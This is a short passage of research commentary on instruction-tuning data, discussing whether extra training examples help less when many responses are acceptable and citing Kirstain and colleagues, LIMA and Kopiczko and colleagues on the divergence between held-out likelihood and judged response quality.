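Most conversational requests have many good responses, so an additional example may show the model one more acceptable answer without correcting any mistake. If so, more data should help less as the range of acceptable responses widens. Kirstain and colleagues' results do not clearly confirm this. The format with the fewest restrictions gained least, but its questions still had definite correct answers, and the formats differed in whether the model had to recall them.

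A proper test would vary the number of acceptable responses while keeping the task the same, but there seems to be no such experiment. *LIMA* offers an indirect sign. As training went on, its model assigned lower probability to unseen Stack Exchange answers, while ChatGPT graded the model's responses more highly, as one would expect if the model was finding other good ways to respond. However, Kopiczko and colleagues saw the same divergence with long chains of thought, on tests where every question had one correct answer.
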